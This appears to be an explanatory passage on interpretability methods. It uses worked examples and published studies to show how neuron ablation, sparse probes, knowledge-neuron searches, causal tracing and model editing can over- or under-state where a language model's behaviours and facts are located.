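| It needs few weights | Set all other weights to zero and measure the behaviour | Whether those weights also do other things |
| The same few parts serve nothing else | Remove them and look for damage on a wide range of other text | Damage on text outside the sample |

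A behaviour can be located in one place when we count features but spread out when we count weights. For example, suppose a single feature carries the behaviour, and the feature's direction involves 100 neurons, each with 4,096 input weights and 4,096 output weights. Then 819,200 weights take part.

### Removing neurons and removing directions

To see how a search can miss such a feature, let its direction d have the entry 0.1 for each of the 100 neurons and 0 for all others, so that its length is 1. At strength a, the feature adds 0.1a to each of the 100 outputs. A later layer that reads along d recovers

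d · h = 100 × 0.1 × 0.1a = a

Setting one of these neurons to zero removes 0.01a, which leaves 99% of the feature's strength. Replacing h with h − (d · h)d removes the whole feature. A search that zeroes one neuron at a time and lists those with an effect above 5% would find none. Someone might conclude that the layer plays no part in the behaviour, even though the behaviour depends entirely on a single feature in that layer.

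Looking for neurons that correlate with the feature doesn't work much better. Suppose the feature is present on half of the inputs and adds 1 to each output, while everything else makes each output vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The best cut-off on one neuron's output then correctly classifies only 69% of inputs as having the feature or not. When the feature is present, the sum of all 100 outputs rises by 100. The sum has a standard deviation of 10, so a cut-off halfway between its averages with and without the feature is wrong on fewer than one in a million inputs.

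Removing a direction can also damage other features. If another feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with d, removing d reduces that feature's strength by 25%. The fourth claim therefore needs testing for directions as well as neurons.

The opposite mistake is to treat a rarely active neuron as a specialist. Imagine a neuron that fires on 0.3% of tokens, split equally between chess notation, tax law and Welsh place names. If zeroing it raises the loss by 1 on each of these tokens, testing only on chess games will make it look like a chess neuron. Measuring the average loss on ordinary text won't correct this, because the average rises by only 0.003. A better check is to record where the loss rises most and read those passages.

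Real models have neurons like this. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for neurons that respond to a type of fact, such as who founded a company, regardless of which company it is. Some neurons were strongly associated with several types, including types with little in common, and deactivating them made the model worse at those types. In other cases, deactivating neurons for one type of fact improved performance on another, so a test for side effects should look for improvements as well as declines.

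### Necessity, sufficiency and backups

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if the behaviour continues even when all other components lose their normal values. The quote-closing circuit described earlier passed both tests, but many components pass only one.

Suppose neurons A and B each contribute 1 to a total. If the behaviour requires a total of at least 1, either neuron is sufficient and neither is necessary. Removing just one of them then doesn't affect the behaviour, so testing neurons one at a time makes both look unneeded, even though the network uses both on every input. If the behaviour requires a total of 2, both neurons are necessary and neither is sufficient alone.

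Transformers can also compensate when researchers ablate a component. Later components change their outputs and partly restore the behaviour, which *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes as self-repair. The measured effect is then smaller than the component's normal contribution, so a small effect is weak evidence that the component is idle.

Testing every pair of neurons would reveal simple backups, but a layer with 3,072 neurons has about 4.7 million pairs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) starts from a set of components already known to matter. It measures the effect of ablating each remaining component, once with the known set in place and once with it removed, and ranks components by how much the effect grows. In the example with a required total of 1, removing B has no effect while A is present but ends the behaviour once A is gone, so B would rank high.

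### What to put in a removed neuron's place

Besides zero and the neuron's average, there is a third common replacement value: resampling uses the neuron's output on a different input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats these options as different doses of the same intervention, and two neurons show how much the dose can vary:

| Neuron | Average output | Output on the task | Change with zero ablation | Change with mean ablation |
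|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost constant | 5 | 6 | −6 | −1 |
| Silent on 99% of tokens | 0.1 | 10 | −10 | −9.9 |

The choice of ablation method hardly matters for the neuron that rarely fires, but only mean ablation isolates what the extra 1 contributes in the almost constant neuron. High activation sparsity therefore makes ablation results easier to interpret, though it doesn't show which neurons matter.

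Anyone reporting a mean ablation should also state which inputs they averaged over. If a neuron outputs 8 on Python code and 0 on other text, replacing its output with the average over Python code leaves its signal intact, but using an average over mixed text removes most of it.

In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), three ways of removing the same components had effects on the same predictions that differed by at most seven percentage points. The choice of method is likely to matter more when testing sufficiency, because nearly the whole network is then set to replacement values. The remaining components can also fail because they have lost the components that supply their input. The paper's search therefore adds those components back until the prediction returns, and it found sets of as few as eight components, out of 46,080, that reproduce a prediction. Failed searches had collected an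 average of 489 components, so a larger set is not necessarily closer to being sufficient. The successful sets describe only the predictions for which the search succeeded.

### Finding neurons with sparse probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, restricted each probe to at most k neurons and varied k from 256 down to 1. They tested more than 100 properties, including the language of a text and a person's occupation, in seven Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

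In early layers, properties often involved several polysemantic neurons. For example, three neurons respond to the phrase "social security" but respond little to either word alone. Each also responds to unrelated text, sometimes more strongly. Their summed output separates the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. In middle layers, single neurons seemed to correspond to broader properties, such as "this text is in French".

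These results show that a few neurons are enough to read certain features. That depends on how features line up with neurons, which is different from activation sparsity, feature sparsity and weight sparsity. In case 7 of the eight small networks, a probe needs only one neuron to detect the feature, but all eight neurons fire. The results therefore don't show that few neurons fire, because a probe doesn't measure activation sparsity.

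A neuron can also have other roles despite a good probe score. Suppose a neuron fires on every chess move and on 0.1% of other tokens. In a test set with equal numbers of chess moves and other tokens, 99.9% of its activity comes from chess. If chess moves make up only 0.01% of real text, chess accounts for just 9% of its activity there. Gurnee and colleagues found a milder case in a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with a score above 0.95 out of 1. Less than half of its activity came from titles, and the rest came from section headings.

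Reading the passages where a neuron fires most strongly is also not enough. One neuron in the smallest model responds to many different phrases, but when researchers searched 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples came from German words beginning with "Schönhe".

To test whether the French neurons matter, Gurnee and colleagues set them to zero. In the model with 70 million parameters, zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and left other text almost unaffected. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the increase was only 0.2%. A neuron can therefore be a reliable sign of French even when the model's performance on French text depends little on it. Other parts of the larger model may compensate for the missing neuron, or the neuron may never have contributed much. Zeroing one neuron can't show which explanation is right.

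The researchers acknowledge that probes offer limited insight into causes and may miss redundant neurons. If two neurons carry the same information, a probe restricted to one neuron will select one of them and leave out the other. Removing the selected neuron from the data and probing again would reveal the second. The researchers also consider it extremely difficult to prove that a neuron is monosemantic, since any sample could miss very rare features. They respond to these concerns by noting that they checked each case study with other evidence, such as ablations and the neurons' effects on the predicted words.

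Later work applies sparse probes to dictionary latents. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), for example, uses the best one or five latents on 113 yes-or-no language tasks. This tests whether a few latents carry a property, but the result depends on the dictionary. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), larger autoencoders may learn narrower, combined concepts because these improve sparsity. If "French" splits into "French legal text" and "French conversation", one latent is no longer enough to identify French, although the language model has not changed.

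### The dispute over knowledge neurons

Probes find neurons that reveal a property of the input. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) instead looked for neurons that help a model state a fact. They used BERT-base, an older model that fills in missing words and has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. Their data covered 27,738 facts of 34 types, with several wordings for each fact, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

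Their method raises one neuron's output from zero to its normal value w̄ and adds up the effect on P, the probability of the correct answer:

score = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα = P(w̄) − P(0)

Here P′ is the slope of the probability with respect to the neuron's output, and the researchers approximate the integral in 20 steps. The right-hand side follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the score is the drop in probability when that one neuron is set to zero. The score therefore has the same limitation as any other search that tests one neuron at a time.

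For each wording, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons whose score was at least 20% of the highest. Suppose contributions add up, and one neuron accounts for 10% of the answer's probability while 100 others account for 0.9% each. This rule would keep the one neuron and discard the 100, which together contribute nine times as much.

The researchers then kept only neurons shared by many wordings of the same fact. They adjusted how many wordings had to share a neuron until the average number of neurons per fact was between 2 and 5. Their choice of range therefore partly determined the average of 4.13, as the L0 of a TopK autoencoder is chosen in advance, so the average doesn't measure how many neurons a fact needs.

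Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their outputs raised it by 31.17%. Setting the neurons with the largest outputs to zero lowered the probability by only 1.47%, so the size of a neuron's output was a poor guide to its effect on the answer. Two facts of different types shared an average of only 0.09 selected neurons.

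Dai and colleagues also found that the selected neurons were much more active on texts that mention both the subject and the answer (an average output of 0.485) than on texts that mention only the subject (0.019). The experiments therefore show selective firing, which is related to activation sparsity, and a partial effect on the answer. Anyone who says the fact is stored in four neurons is assuming that it needs few weights, which partial effects can't establish. For example, a 29% drop could take the correct answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.57, and that answer would still rank first.

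In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". They found the plural neuron with every combination of a plural word and a noun that they tested. Zeroing it made the plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that merely occurs more often with plural nouns.

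Across four grammar tests, zeroing the selected neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. For edits to facts based on knowledge neurons, Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that these neurons store patterns of word use and that these patterns should not be called knowledge.

That conclusion combines two questions. Finding neurons for grammar doesn't disprove that other neurons help with facts, and whether a word pattern counts as knowledge is partly a matter of definition. The stronger objection to a claim about location is that few answers were overturned, which shows that the rest of the model can usually produce the same answer without the selected neurons.

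Dai and colleagues had already described their interventions as a proof of concept. They noted that if the neurons for a type of fact were more widely distributed, more of them would have to be changed. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) also argues that facts may be spread across many neurons that each contribute little, which would explain why the neurons a search finds have limited influence.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) offer a more recent defence of individual neurons in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one person, place or thing, whatever the prompt says about it. For 200 well-known entities in the language model Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top candidates were in the first six of 28 layers.

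To test necessity, the researchers multiplied each candidate neuron's output by factors as low as −3. When they multiplied the Obama neuron's output by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 had a comparable selective effect. Reversing a neuron's output is a stronger intervention than setting it to zero. A neuron that normally outputs 6 would output −18, which shifts the input to later layers in the opposite direction. A model that could still recall the facts with the neuron's output at zero might therefore fail this test.

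To test whether a single neuron was enough for the model to answer a question about an entity, Yona and colleagues replaced the entity's name with "X", gave X the average activation of many entities and then switched on the named entity's neuron. They used 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present. The right answer was among the five most likely next tokens in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron or none. They chose the best strength for each entity from nine values, up to 200 times the neuron's usual departure from the average, and acknowledge that this may inflate the results.

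The comparison with the wrong neuron still makes this strong evidence that one neuron can point the model to an entity. It doesn't show that the neuron contains the facts, since the remaining layers are intact and can supply them, so Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as access points. Some of these neurons also serve more than one entity. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. The researchers found weaker causal evidence in the other six models they tested.

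Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, studied the last layer of GPT-2 Small and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He applied Dai and colleagues' method to 20 prompts and found many of the same neurons each time, eight of them in at least 16 prompts. If the neurons stored separate facts, the method should find different ones for different prompts. Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points. This is odd because the method scores neurons by how much that probability drops without them. Either the neurons interact strongly or the ranking included large negative scores. The study covers one layer and few prompts, and Balogh leaves open whether the result applies to BERT.

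### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

If a model stored a fact in one place, editing that place should be the best way to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, could complete correctly.

The researchers locate facts with causal tracing. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle". Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then copy activations from the run without noise into the noisy one, five layers at a time. If the probability recovers to 0.462, the tracing effect is 0.5, because half of the lost probability is restored.

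They also edited each fact in several layers with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If tracing showed where to edit, the edits should have worked best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

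A ceiling effect could explain part of this result. ROME's average success score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

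Causal tracing measures which activations carry information about a fact while the model runs. Using it to choose where to edit assumes that the weights to change are in the same layers. The researchers suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

They still see some value in tracing. It helped to show that the last word of the subject is important, and ROME works better when it edits that word's representation. Niu and colleagues agree with the findings on tracing but reject the broader suggestion that understanding a model may not help to change it. They think researchers need to understand the whole circuit, including attention, rather than one kind of component.

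Even a highly successful edit is weak evidence of location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a language model answer more truthfully by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple intervention, heads chosen by probes worked much better than random ones. After the intervention was optimised for each set of heads, the chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the model, but random sets often did too. When the researchers edited one head at a time, five of 24 randomly picked heads were equally effective, and none of the five had scored well with the probes.

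The first comparison seemed to confirm the location only because the simple intervention suited the chosen heads. A fair control therefore needs edits at random locations that are optimised just as carefully. Wang and Veitch did find that the chosen heads had a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so those heads may still differ in some way that isn't visible in the written answers.

Locating a behaviour before editing it can still help. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) narrowed the search for facts from layers to neurons, and reports better results than several other methods that locate facts before editing them. It compared complete methods, so the results don't show how much the location contributed. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared localised edits with ordinary fine-tuning for correcting AI agents' mistakes. In a Qwen model, the localised edit did better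 in all three runs with at most a third as many trainable parameters. It failed in Gemma, Nemo and OLMo-3 models, and the result for Phi-4 was unstable. A location's usefulness for editing therefore has to be tested in each model.

### Rewording an overclaim

A typical overclaim would be: "BERT stores each fact in about four neurons." The experiments of Dai and colleagues support a narrower statement:

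In BERT-base, a search adjusted to return two to five neurons per fact selected 4.13 on average. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average. Facts of different types shared almost no selected neurons.

The researchers would also have to show that the model can still recall the fact when the other neurons lose their normal values to justify "stores". To justify "only there", they would have to remove the selected neurons, search again for backups and test directions that involve many neurons.
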